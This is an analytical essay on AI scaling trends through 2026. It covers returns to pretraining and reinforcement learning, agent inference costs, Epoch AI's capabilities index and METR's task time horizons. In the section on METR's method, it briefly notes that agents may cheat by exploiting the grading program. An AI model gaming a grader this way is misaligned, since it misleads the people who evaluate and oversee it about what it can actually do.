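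Developers can also have models write new training text. In 2024, OpenAI employees and AI researchers told The Information that this synthetic data made new models resemble the old ones too closely. The problem may have eased by 2026. AI Info Trend's *2026 AI Index*, a summary of Stanford University's yearly survey of the field, reports that synthetic data and more careful data selection are reducing the data bottleneck. Synthetic text is most promising where a program can check it, as with proofs or code, because developers can then discard the errors. Reinforcement learning can also replace text altogether with tasks that are checked automatically. Neither method helps much in subjects where nobody can easily tell a good answer from a bad one.

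### The models of 2026

Outsiders have little information for estimating the training compute of closed models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos, for which there is only an informal guess. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the capability jump that came with Mythos Preview, quotes the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who speculates that training the model took around 10^27 operations. He bases this on Anthropic's overall supply of compute, not on knowledge of the training run. He also expected larger or better pretraining to account for a substantial part of the gains of Mythos and of an OpenAI model in development under the name Spud.

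If Greenblatt is right, Mythos took about 50 times the compute of GPT-4, and developers have returned to larger pretraining runs, as Epoch AI expected. The hardware would have allowed a run of that size. A contributor to *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027*, a forum discussion, calculates that the raw compute of the largest training systems has grown twelvefold every two years since 2022, or 144-fold over four years. A run that used the same share of a 2026 system's capacity as GPT-4 used of a 2022 system's would take about 3 × 10^27 operations, three times Greenblatt's guess.

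In a passage that *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes, Anthropic attributes the jump to research advances that its staff made without significant help from the AI models of the time. The company calls this its most direct evidence, but also the evidence it can least substantiate in public, because the details are sensitive. Better methods and a larger run could both have contributed. Without published figures for Mythos, Claude Fable or GPT-6 Astra, nobody outside the companies can tell how much each contributed to these models' gains.

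There is better evidence on the narrower question of what caused the acceleration at Anthropic after October 2025. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, in The Indian Express, reports that METR is "confident" that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. This finding does not establish how much the steady yearly growth in compute contributed to progress.

METR's own explanation, AI assistance with research, is still in dispute. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist suggests in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024) that Anthropic may simply have benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning a year later than OpenAI did. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) acknowledges that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations. None of these accounts treats larger pretraining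 runs as the main cause.

Pretraining compute may not have been the main source of progress for some time. *My picture of the present in AI* attributes perhaps 60% or 80% of AI progress to better algorithms, and the rest to sources that include more training compute and more spending on data. On that estimate, progress would continue more slowly even if pretraining runs stopped growing. It could slow by more than those shares suggest, because researchers need compute to find better algorithms.

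### The case that scaling is near its end

In November 2026, the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), a Stanford project that convenes an expert panel every five years, described the limits of scaling. *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the panel's view that scaling drove the main advances of the past five years, but that new high-quality data is running short and compute for frontier models costs too much. The panel expects the next phase to depend on better algorithms, smaller models and more time for models to reason.

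One of the panel's 12 members, the computer scientist Sara Hooker, had made a more detailed case in her essay *On the Slow Death of Scaling* (2025). She argues that the relationship between compute and performance has become highly uncertain, and that small models now often beat much larger ones. For example, Llama 3 8B outperforms the older Falcon 180B, which has more than 20 times as many parameters. Llama 3 8B was trained on more text, but by the usual rule of 6 operations per parameter per token, its training took only about a fifth as much compute as Falcon's. Hooker also stresses that scaling laws predict pretraining loss much more reliably than they predict what a model will be able to do.

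Hooker's examples are good evidence that methods have improved and that size is a poor guide to ability across generations. They are weaker evidence about returns to scale, because the small models are newer than the large ones they beat. A fair test would train a small and a large model with the same methods and data. Developers still sell families of models in which the larger ones are usually more capable, so scale still brings some benefit. Like Sutskever, Hooker also has a commercial interest in the outcome, since she co-founded a company that aims to build AI that adapts efficiently without relying on ever larger models.

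Marcus believes that company leaders are coming to share his doubts about pure scaling. In *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, he reports Altman's bet that researchers will find a new architecture that improves on the transformer, the design behind current language models, as much as the transformer improved on its predecessor. But Altman could expect a better design and still think the current one is worth scaling up, and a new design would probably also need a lot of compute.

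The AI100 panel does not forecast a general slowdown. Smith (2026) lists the panel's 12 conclusions in *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream*. The first is that data and compute constraints are moving the frontier toward reasoning and inference compute. In the last, the panel calls the pace of the past five years unprecedented and expects the next five to be just as surprising if it continues.

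## Returns to reinforcement learning and longer thinking

If reasoning is taking over from larger pretraining runs, as the AI100 panel expects, the first premise depends on how much models improve with more compute for reasoning. Developers can use that compute for reinforcement learning or to let the finished model think for longer. Both raise scores, usually at the same time, so it is easy to credit one with gains from the other.

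In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) had models attempt each mathematics problem 16 times. Training favours the better attempts over the worse ones, so a model learns nothing from a problem if all 16 attempts are right or all 16 are wrong. Reasoning also tends to grow longer during this training, and the researchers had to cut off the longest chains to keep training stable.

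Reinforcement learning makes a model somewhat better even when it thinks no longer than before. But in Ord's reading, most of an early reasoning model's gain came from its new ability to make good use of chains of thought about 30 times as long. This longer thinking costs far more than the training. For a company that spends $100 million on pretraining and $100 million a year on answering requests, reinforcement learning on the scale of the first reasoning models might add $1 million to the cost of training. Thirty times as much thinking on every request would raise the yearly cost of answering them to $3 billion.

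### What Ord reads off OpenAI's charts

OpenAI announced its first reasoning model, o1, with two charts of its score on the AIME mathematics contest. One plots the score against the compute used for reinforcement learning, the other against inference compute. The horizontal axes have no numbers, but both are logarithmic and cover roughly a hundredfold increase. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a reply to Ord, retraces his reading of the charts. In that reading, a hundredfold increase in inference compute raised the score from about 20% to about 80%, while the same increase in reinforcement learning compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. The reinforcement learning trend is about half as steep, so going from 20% to 80% along it would take 10,000 times the compute.

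The ceiling at 100% doesn't explain the difference. Measured in odds, which have no ceiling, longer thinking improved the model's chances by a factor of 16 (from 1:4 to 4:1), while the extra training improved them by a factor of about 4. Matching the gain from longer thinking would take a second hundredfold increase in training. As a general rule, multiplying reinforcement learning compute by *k* helps about as much as multiplying inference compute by the square root of *k*.

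Ord checked the rule against later models. OpenAI's training curve for o3, the successor to o1, rises from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in training, as the rule predicts. OpenAI gave o3 about ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1, and o1 needs about three times as many tokens to match it. On two other benchmarks, o3 also needs about three times as many tokens to match GPT-5. This last comparison is weak evidence because it fits the rule only if GPT-5 had another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning, and OpenAI has not published the figure.

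He compared this with pretraining, where each generation from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about 100 times the compute of the one before. According to two published estimates, a hundredfold increase in training compute is worth about a thousandfold increase in inference compute. Under the square-root rule, reinforcement learning compute would therefore have to grow a millionfold to match the gain from one such generation.

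Despite these poor returns, scaling up reinforcement learning was well worth doing at first, because it started with so little compute. The table extends one of Ord's examples, with pretraining compute set to 1.

| Reinforcement learning | Total training compute | Total grows by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 to 0.1 | 1.01 to 1.1 | 1.09 |
| 0.1 to 1 | 1.1 to 2 | 1.8 |
| 1 to 10 | 2 to 11 | 5.5 |
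| 10 to 100 | 11 to 101 | 9.2 |

Each row shows the same improvement, about as much as tripling the length of the model's thinking. The improvement in the first row takes 9% more training compute, while the one in the last row multiplies training compute by more than nine. A chart from xAI suggested that by July 2025 Grok 4 was already using as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were close behind, and that after perhaps one more tenfold increase in reinforcement learning, further gains would no longer be possible with little extra compute. He also thought growth in pretraining had stalled, so developers would have to rely mainly on longer thinking, which takes extra compute every time the model is used.

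Epoch AI agrees with much of this. It accepts that more thinking is often the cheaper option for tasks a model can already solve by thinking long enough, and that reinforcement learning lets models solve harder tasks largely by making longer outputs useful. It doubts the 10,000-fold figure, which was estimated from the slopes of charts with few data points and unlabelled axes. OpenAI also had little reason to economise on reinforcement learning when it was such a small part of the budget, so the early curves may reflect wasteful first attempts.

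### A curve with a ceiling

Khatri and colleagues published what OpenAI did not, a training curve with numbers on both axes. They spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours comparing methods of reinforcement learning, and fitted this formula to the results:

*R*(*C*) = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀) / (1 + (*C*mid / *C*)^*B*)

*R*(*C*) is the share of attempts at held-out problems that succeed after training with compute *C*, and *R*₀ is the share at the start. *A* is the ceiling on *R*(*C*). *C*mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and *B* sets how steeply the curve rises.

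In their longest run, they trained an 8-billion-parameter model for 100,000 GPU-hours. They fitted the curve to the first half of the run, which gave a *B* of 1.70 and a ceiling of 64.5%, and the second half followed it closely. A power law of the kind used for pretraining, fitted to the same half, predicted that the model would eventually solve every problem.

With those values, a reinforcement learning run on a fixed model and a fixed set of problems has achieved 98% of its total possible gain by ten times the midpoint compute. Another tenfold increase can add at most the remaining 2%. Pretraining, with an exponent of 0.05, removes only about a tenth of the remaining error with each tenfold increase in compute, but the reductions continue.

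However, some changes to training can raise the ceiling. In one of the weaker methods, more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the fitted ceiling from 52% to 61%. Letting the model write up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed early progress but also raised the ceiling. A much larger model surpassed the small one's performance with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. A better base model therefore makes later training more productive, which is one more reason to expect developers to return to larger pretraining runs.

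Epoch AI uses this study to argue against Ord. The best method in it had more than twice the slope of GRPO, a widely used older method. If OpenAI's later methods also had twice the slope of those behind the o1 chart, reinforcement learning would be as productive as longer thinking, and Ord's 10,000-fold increase would shrink to a hundredfold one. Epoch AI notes that the experiments used far less compute than o1 or o3, so the ratio may not hold at that scale, but Ord's estimate still depends heavily on the slope.

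Whether the gains extend beyond the problems used in training matters more for research. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a 12-billion-parameter model from Google's Gemma family and a 14-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both got better at mathematics, but on many other kinds of task one improved while the other got worse. How well an early training curve predicted later performance also varied with the subject. These results only partly support Ruthenis's doubt that training on checkable tasks carries over to other tasks, because he expected no transfer and there was a little.

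Cheng and colleagues also tested whether the training adds abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable, by letting the models try each problem up to 1,024 times. Most often, training raised the share of problems solved on the first attempt but lowered the share solved at least once in 1,024 attempts, especially in mathematics. This would happen if the models came to rely on their most common methods and dropped some rare ones that occasionally worked. On a planning task called BoxNet, which the Qwen model rarely solved on the first attempt before training, training raised both first-attempt success, from 3.8% to 9.9%, and success within 1,024 attempts, from 34% to 51%.

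In 12.7% of its answers, the trained model used a reasoning approach that appeared in none of the original model's 16 answers to the same question. The original model may use some of these approaches too rarely for them to appear in 16 answers. The training also lasted only 200 steps, compared with 7,400 in Khatri and colleagues' longest run. Frontier companies train for longer and on many more kinds of task, so their results could differ.

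### The hourly cost of an agent

If much of the progress comes from longer thinking, its price matters as much as the scores. METR's measurements of task length do not include price. Ord raised this concern in a December 2025 essay, *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, where he asked what an agent costs per hour of human work. If an agent costs $20 to run on a task that takes a person two hours, its hourly cost is $10, however long the agent takes.

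METR had published a chart plotting the length of task that several models can complete half the time against the money spent. The line for human engineers is straight, at about $120 an hour. Each model's line rises steeply at first and then flattens. Ord marked the point on each model's line where the hourly cost is lowest and the point where spending 10% more increases task length by only 1%.

OpenAI's o3 cost $40 an hour at its cheapest and $350 an hour on the longest tasks it could manage, which were an hour and a half. Grok 4's hourly cost rose from 40 cents at its cheapest to $13 on its longest tasks. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, or about $10 and $240 per task, so a task less than three times as long cost nearly 25 times as much. These figures are for tasks on which the agent fails half the time.

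Models that could handle longer tasks also tended to have higher hourly costs. Ord calls this moderate evidence that the hourly cost is rising exponentially, and infers that practical use will lag further and further behind METR's trend. He acknowledges that the chart covered only a few models, that he did not plot cost against release date, and that METR's prices for the OpenAI models, whose hourly costs came closest to human wages, were estimates that may have been several times too high.

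Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* objects that a rising inference bill can simply mean that agents are doing bigger jobs. A two-day project also costs more than a two-hour one when people do it. Spending a growing fraction of the human cost on the same job can't continue indefinitely, since at some point it becomes cheaper to hire the human. Redwood Research suspects that most of the progress in 2025 was sustainable, with new models doing longer tasks at the same small fraction of human cost. The post's charts illustrate the distinction with invented data, so they don't show which kind of progress dominated.

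Ord's hourly cost already adjusts for the size of the task, so the objection does not refute his finding. But he compares each model at its own cheapest point or at the limit of its abilities. A company deciding whether to use agents would want to know the longest task they can do at, say, a tenth of the human cost. That length could grow quickly even while agents working at their limits become more expensive.

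### How long a high price lasts

Epoch AI's main reply to Ord is that high prices fall fast. In April 2025, o4-mini used about 43 million tokens to answer about 27% of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics questions. That December, GPT-5.2 used about 5 million for the same share. Each token cost more, but the total cost fell about threefold in eight months, or roughly fivefold at a yearly rate. Epoch AI very roughly estimates that the cost of a given level of capability generally falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, thanks to smaller models trained on the output of large ones, more concise reasoning and better chips. It cautions that these small models tend to be brittle, and that benchmarks may overstate their abilities.

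Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found much the same range using far more data. They combined old price lists with counts of the tokens that models used on three benchmarks, from April 2024 to November 2025. For models that offered the best performance at their price, the cost of a fixed score fell about 5 times a year on GPQA, the graduate-level science questions, and about 12 times a year on a mathematics test. They attribute a fall of about threefold a year to better algorithms and the rest to cheaper hardware and competition.

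Over the same period, the cost of running the best available model rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, depending on the benchmark. The questions did not change, so the increase came from bigger models and longer reasoning, not larger tasks. With the cost of a run held fixed, progress on GPQA was about half as fast, which suggests that higher spending accounted for the other half. The effect was much smaller for mathematics and software. The GPQA result also depends on which models are included. Among the seven that set new records, adjusting for cost made no difference, though seven is too few to say much.

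The two trends are compatible. Suppose an agent can do a job at three times the human cost, roughly Ord's estimate for o3 on its longest tasks. If prices fall 5 to 10 times a year, the agent matches the human cost after six to eight months. Now suppose that each year's best agent starts at three times the hourly cost of the last one. The wait for the best agent to match the human cost then grows by six to eight months every year, and the length of task worth handing to an agent grows 60 to 70% as fast as the headline trend. Under these assumptions, Ord is right that the gap widens, but affordable capability keeps growing at a good pace.

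This calculation uses prices from question-and-answer tests, but research agents do a different kind of work. The closest of the three benchmarks to that work is SWE-bench Verified, which tests models on bugs in real software. Gundlach and colleagues had only 13 suitable data points for it and estimated that prices fell 4.7-fold a year, with a confidence interval from a rise of nearly 50% a year to a 32-fold fall. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* also warns that a shortage of computing capacity may raise the price of frontier models for agents that work through long documents and histories, while everyday users move to smaller models.

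A high price is also acceptable if the work is worth more. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread with Toby Ord*, a reader raised OpenAI's argument that costs are growing exponentially but so is the value of what the models do, and that the revenue pays for the next round of computing. A company might well pay more than a human wage for an hour of a model's work on AI research, because good researchers are scarce and a few months' lead can be valuable.

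### Extra computation on long tasks

A company that runs an agent overnight on a research problem needs to know whether the later hours will achieve anything. *Long-Horizon Scaling* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied ten models on 71 long research and engineering tasks, such as speeding up a program or proving theorems. The agent can keep improving its best solution, for up to 12 hours on some tasks.

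Their formula for the average score in each task category also uses odds. Each doubling of computation multiplies the odds by 2^*κ*, where *κ* depends on the model and the kind of task. If *κ* is 0.2, a doubling raises a score of 50% by 3.5 points but a score of 90% by only 1.2. Models can start with similar scores and then diverge, as Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did on formal mathematics. In system optimisation, three of the four models had made over 90% of their later gains by the time they had used 60% of their budget, while GLM 5.2 had made only 72%.

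The researchers then compared these patterns with each model's scores on 29 ordinary benchmarks. In software engineering, models that scored higher on coding and tool use tended to reach a higher final result, while those that scored higher on scientific reasoning tended to keep improving late in the run. If this holds, a company that relies on a short trial could choose the wrong model to leave running. But these correlations are fragile, because each category had only four or five models. Adding the benchmark scores also improved the forecasts only modestly, reducing the average error to 2.3 points from 2.5 for a curve fitted to each model's early progress alone.

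On average, scores rose from 38.3 at an early checkpoint to 44.9 at the end of the run, which took two and a half to three times as much computation. But the share of models still improving on a given task fell from 83% in the first interval to 48% in the last, so the later gains came from fewer models. Zheng and colleagues used this finding to design a rule for stopping runs that had probably finished improving. In replays of past runs, the rule saved about a third of the time and lost 2 to 3% of the score. Nobody outside the team can yet reproduce that result in full, because the team has withheld some of its data. If the result holds, a good part of what companies spend on long runs brings almost no improvement, and they could cut the cost of agents without better models.

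### The first premise and the models of 2026

For a fixed model and method, extra compute brings smaller and smaller gains, whether a developer uses it for training or for thinking. The first premise is well supported in that sense, but it is much weaker as a claim about dollars over time, because new methods keep getting better results from the same compute and the price of any given result falls quickly.

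Spending growth suggests roughly when Ord's slowdown should appear. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's compute spending at close to $40 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in 2023, and rising about fourfold a year. If training budgets grow at the same rate, a company whose reinforcement learning already costs as much as its pretraining can afford the next tenfold increase in reinforcement learning after about 15 months, and each later one after about 20. Earlier increases did not have to wait for the budget to grow, so gains from reinforcement learning should slow even if budgets keep growing fourfold a year, and slow further if they don't.

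The models of 2026 have not shown this slowing so far, and METR found that progress at Anthropic instead sped up after October 2025. This does not refute Ord, who dated the slowing to 2027 and later and allowed for one more cheap jump after GPT-5. Better training methods, larger base models or higher spending could each have postponed the slowing, but the companies don't publish how they divide their compute among the three.

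## The pace of measured progress

Forecasts of when research will be automated depend on how much models improve per year, whatever the improvement costs. No single test can track this for long, because models from 2023 would have scored near zero on a test hard enough for models from 2026. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index and METR's measurements of task length are meant to avoid this problem. By both measures, progress sped up in 2024, and neither has shown a clear slowdown since.

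### How Epoch AI builds its index

Some models have taken both old benchmarks and new ones, and Epoch AI uses this overlap to stitch the benchmarks together. Its statistical model gives each AI system a capability *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope *a*. The expected score is then:

score = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*a* × (*C* − *D*)))

A system whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. With a slope of 0.2, a system 10 points better scores 88%, and one 20 points better scores 98%. The second 10 points add far fewer correct answers than the first but count equally in the index, so the ceiling on any one test doesn't flatten it. Epoch AI chooses the values that best fit all the known scores together. It fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

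The table gives some of the models that led the index when they came out, from Epoch AI's data of September 2026.

| Model | Release | Index | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | April 2024 | 127.6 | 123.0–128.8 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | fixed |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 153.0–157.2 |
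| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |

The first two rows support what Marcus wrote in spring 2024, since the frontier rose only 1.4 points in the thirteen months he looked at. But the plateau was ending just as he wrote. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards. The earlier rate is less certain because it relies on scores from before 2023 that Epoch AI calls highly uncertain.

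A later analysis separates models trained to reason at length from those that answer straight away. The best reasoning models have improved by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5. Reasoning also brought a one-off jump. On Epoch AI's two trend lines, the first reasoning models started nearly 5 points above the best non-reasoning models, or about nine months of progress at the old rate.

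The line fitted to reasoning models up to June 2026 predicted that a new top-scoring model in early September would score 165.3. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release that week, scored 167, well within the 90% prediction interval of 162 to 171. With that score, the rate of improvement since GPT-5 is about 16 points a year.

It is harder to say whether progress sped up again in late 2025. The frontier rose about 13 points a year from o1-mini in September 2024 to GPT-5 Pro in October 2025, and about 18 points a year from then to Claude Fable 5. But the scores at either end of the second period could each be off by two or three points, and a straight line fits the whole series well. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, says in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could be explained by a single jump at Claude Mythos, with the same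 rate of progress before and after. He thinks Anthropic's unreleased models rule out that explanation. METR's data included those models when it estimated that progress at the company nearly doubled in speed. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 times for that estimate.

### What a point is worth

A more basic objection is that the points on such an index are not a natural unit. Benchmark scores can show that one model is better than another, but not by how much, so a steady gain of 14 points a year might correspond to improvements that grow or shrink in a more meaningful unit. The spacing between models comes from the S-shaped formula, and a different formula could stretch some parts of the scale and squeeze others.

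The objection is sound, and it weakens any claim that progress has been exactly steady. It is a weaker objection to the claim that progress sped up abruptly in 2024. Smoothly stretching the scale can straighten a gradual curve or bend a straight line, but it multiplies the slopes just before and just after a sudden break by the same factor, so a slope that nearly doubled still nearly doubles. This argument holds only if the change was abrupt, which is hard to establish when a new model takes the lead every few months.

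GPT-4.5 scored 137.6, about 12 points below GPT-5. That gap is a little less than a year's progress at the current rate. Comparisons like this give some sense of scale, but predicting when AI could do a month of research requires a measure in units of work.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR calls the task lengths it reports time horizons. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes its current procedure, which follows the original 2025 paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. METR hires professionals in software, machine learning and security, with about five years' experience on average, to do most of the tasks as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of their successful attempts, so times of one hour and four hours average to two hours. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses expert estimates or times from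 its own quality checks.

The agent then tries each task six times. A program grades the results, and METR's staff review runs in which the agent may have cheated, for example by exploiting the grading program. METR fits a curve to the agent's successes and failures. If *p* is the chance of success on a task that takes a human time *t*, the curve is:

*p* / (1 − *p*) = (*h* / *t*)^*β*

Here *h* is the 50% time horizon, since the odds are even when *t* equals *h*. The exponent *β* sets how quickly success falls off on longer tasks. An 80% success rate means odds of 4 to 1, so if *β* is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. Two charts of the same model can therefore differ by hours if one shows the 50% horizon and the other shows the 80% horizon.

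The horizon doesn't measure how long the agent takes, and agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. It also doesn't mean that an agent has an even chance on every task of that length. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, close to its horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. METR also requires a task to be a coherent piece of work. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems do not count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them in an hour.

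*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives rounded 50% horizons for several leading models. The last column shows the average doubling time since the row above.

| Model | Release | 50% horizon | Months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | – |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | 6.3 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | 3.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 3.0 |

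METR originally estimated that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026 it replaced its set of 170 tasks with one of 228, which raised the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. On the new set, the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024. The old set gave 109 days for the same period, so the choice of tasks alone shifted the estimate by about a fifth. In March METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curves, and the correction lowered the estimated horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

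### How far to trust the horizons

The last row of the table is the least certain, though it looks like a further acceleration. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, leaving few failures from which to estimate the limit of its abilities. Lee points out that METR's confidence interval for the model ran from 5 to 66 hours. Measured from GPT-5, the horizon's doubling time would be about eight months at the low end of that interval and about six weeks at the high end. METR's David Rein wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

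Errors in the human completion times also affect the horizons. In March 2026, METR estimated that correcting for noise in these times might lower frontier models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though it could not rule out a reduction as small as zero or as large as 60%. The 80% horizons might need to rise by about 20%. ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), an independent reanalysis, found that the horizons are biased downward because METR averages only the successful human attempts. Accounting for the failures raises the horizons by 28 to 47%. If every task's time were off by as much as individual people's times differ, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 up or down.

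The doubling time is much more reliable. It moved by less than 10% in every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis, because an error that multiplies all the task lengths by the same factor raises or lowers the line without changing its slope. An error that grows with task length would change the slope. This could happen if METR gave harder tasks to stronger people, whose faster times would make long tasks look shorter than they are. The true growth would then be faster than METR reports. ErnestScribbler asked METR for data to check this.

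In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus praises the care that went into the tasks but argues that human time is the wrong measure of difficulty. Language models have failed to count the letters in "strawberry", which takes a person seconds, but have completed programming jobs that take a person hours.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) partly supports Marcus. Using results from 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks, Fithian estimated how difficult tasks of each length are for AI, without assuming that every tenfold increase in length adds the same difficulty. Difficulty barely rises between tasks that take a person 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. Outside that range, it rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, as METR assumes. Moving from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier for models than moving from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks.

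This correction makes the recent record look better. The tenfold rise from GPT-4 to o1 took 21 months and was mostly in the easy range. The eighteenfold rise from o1 to Claude Opus 4.6 took 14 months and was entirely in the range where longer tasks are harder.

None of this makes the tasks more realistic. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists ways they differ from ordinary work, all of which METR acknowledges. A program can grade every task, no task involves other agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and mistakes rarely have lasting costs. Witkin concludes that the benchmark reveals almost nothing about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of workers. That goes too far, since an agent that fails on tidy tasks is unlikely to do better on messy ones. But Epoch AI, which found that progress had accelerated on several measures, similarly warns that it may not have accelerated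 as much on tasks whose results are hard to check.

### METR's update of November 2026

METR published new measurements of public models on 20 November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues write in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. The update includes more open-ended tasks and, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original set. The exponential trend continued on tasks that a program can check, while models still lagged behind people on tasks that need judgment.

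Citing figures from The Information, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

A simple extrapolation gives almost the same result. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026. Seven months later, when GPT-6 Astra came out, a doubling time of four months would give 40 hours, a normal working week. A doubling time of seven months would give 24 hours, and one of 89 days would give over 60. Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, made a separate estimate that is also close. Naam reports that Todd used Anthropic's internal capability index to put the best available models at 30 to 40 hours.

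Both figures are rough. "About a working week" is a round number from the press, and the starting point of 12 hours was very uncertain. With the new tasks, the measurement also depends more on judgment about their length, because timing several experts on a job of a few hours is already expensive, and a job of several weeks would cost far more. An estimate that is wrong by a factor of two moves a task by one doubling.

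Naam cites a rule of thumb that the 80% horizon doubles with about every five-point gain on Epoch AI's index. By that rule, the horizon would double every 4.3 months at 14 points a year and every 3.8 months at 16, compared with every ten months at the old rate of 6. The recent pace is therefore similar on both measures. But both rely heavily on programming and other checkable work, so a company that trains its models for such work would raise both.

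### Exponential, faster than exponential, or the start of an S-curve

A constant doubling time means exponential growth. METR tested for this pattern in models released from 2019 to March 2025 and found that an exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, a curve that would reach infinity at a finite date. The test predates most of the faster growth since then.

METR's horizon has grown faster than exponentially since 2019, with its doubling time falling from about seven months to about four. One explanation is that growth shifted once, from one exponential to a steeper one, when reasoning models arrived. Epoch AI dates a 40% acceleration in the horizon to October 2024, a month after OpenAI released its first reasoning models. The other explanation is that each doubling takes less time than the one before. If the next doubling took four months and each later one took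 10% less time than the last, infinitely many would fit into 40 months. No real process would go that far, but forecasts based on the two explanations soon differ enormously.

The doubling times since 2024 do not settle whether progress is slowing. METR's figure was 89 days in January 2026 and is now reportedly 3.6 months, or about 110 days. The apparent slowdown of about 20 days is as large as the shift METR caused in January by changing its tasks, and METR has since corrected its curve fits and changed the tasks again. A comparison with the seven-month figure is safer because that difference is far larger than any of these changes.

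An S-curve would support the argument from slowing returns, because it grows exponentially at first, then slows and levels off at a maximum. METR rejects it because the time horizon has shown no sign of slowing. METR adds that the early part of an S-curve looks so much like an exponential that small differences in the data lead to very different estimates of the maximum.

In the standard formula for an S-curve, the growth rate falls in proportion to how much of the maximum has already been reached. The doubling time is only 11% longer than at the start when the curve reaches a tenth of its maximum, and twice as long when it reaches half. An 11% increase would lengthen a doubling time of four months to about four and a half, which nobody could see in METR's data. If the present horizon is 40 hours, an S-curve that levels off at 400 hours, or ten working weeks, therefore fits the data about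 as well as an exponential.

There is no particular reason to expect the length of tasks AI can complete to stop growing at ten weeks. But many research projects take longer, and the trend alone cannot show that AI will be able to complete them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents' estimated success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks from the company's own research rose from 23% to 46% between March and October 2026, so agents still fail at more than half of these tasks.

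### Tests that no longer measure anything

People often take the speed at which models exhaust new benchmarks as a sign of acceleration. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025) reported that the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from over 100 fields, had risen from about 5% to 25% in less than a year. On FrontierMath, the best score had risen from about 10% to 25%. They added that these gains had come largely without larger training runs, which fits the shift towards reasoning.

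Epoch AI launched FrontierMath's hardest tier in July 2025, when the best score was about 5%. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version with 43 problems, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

Rapid rises in benchmark scores show that progress is fast, but they are weak evidence that it is getting faster. Even when the underlying ability improves at a constant rate, scores stay near zero for a long time, rise quickly and then level off. Under the formula behind Epoch AI's index, the score on a benchmark with a slope of 0.4 goes from 5% to 95% as a model's ability rises by about 15 index points. At a steady 14 points a year, that takes just over a year.

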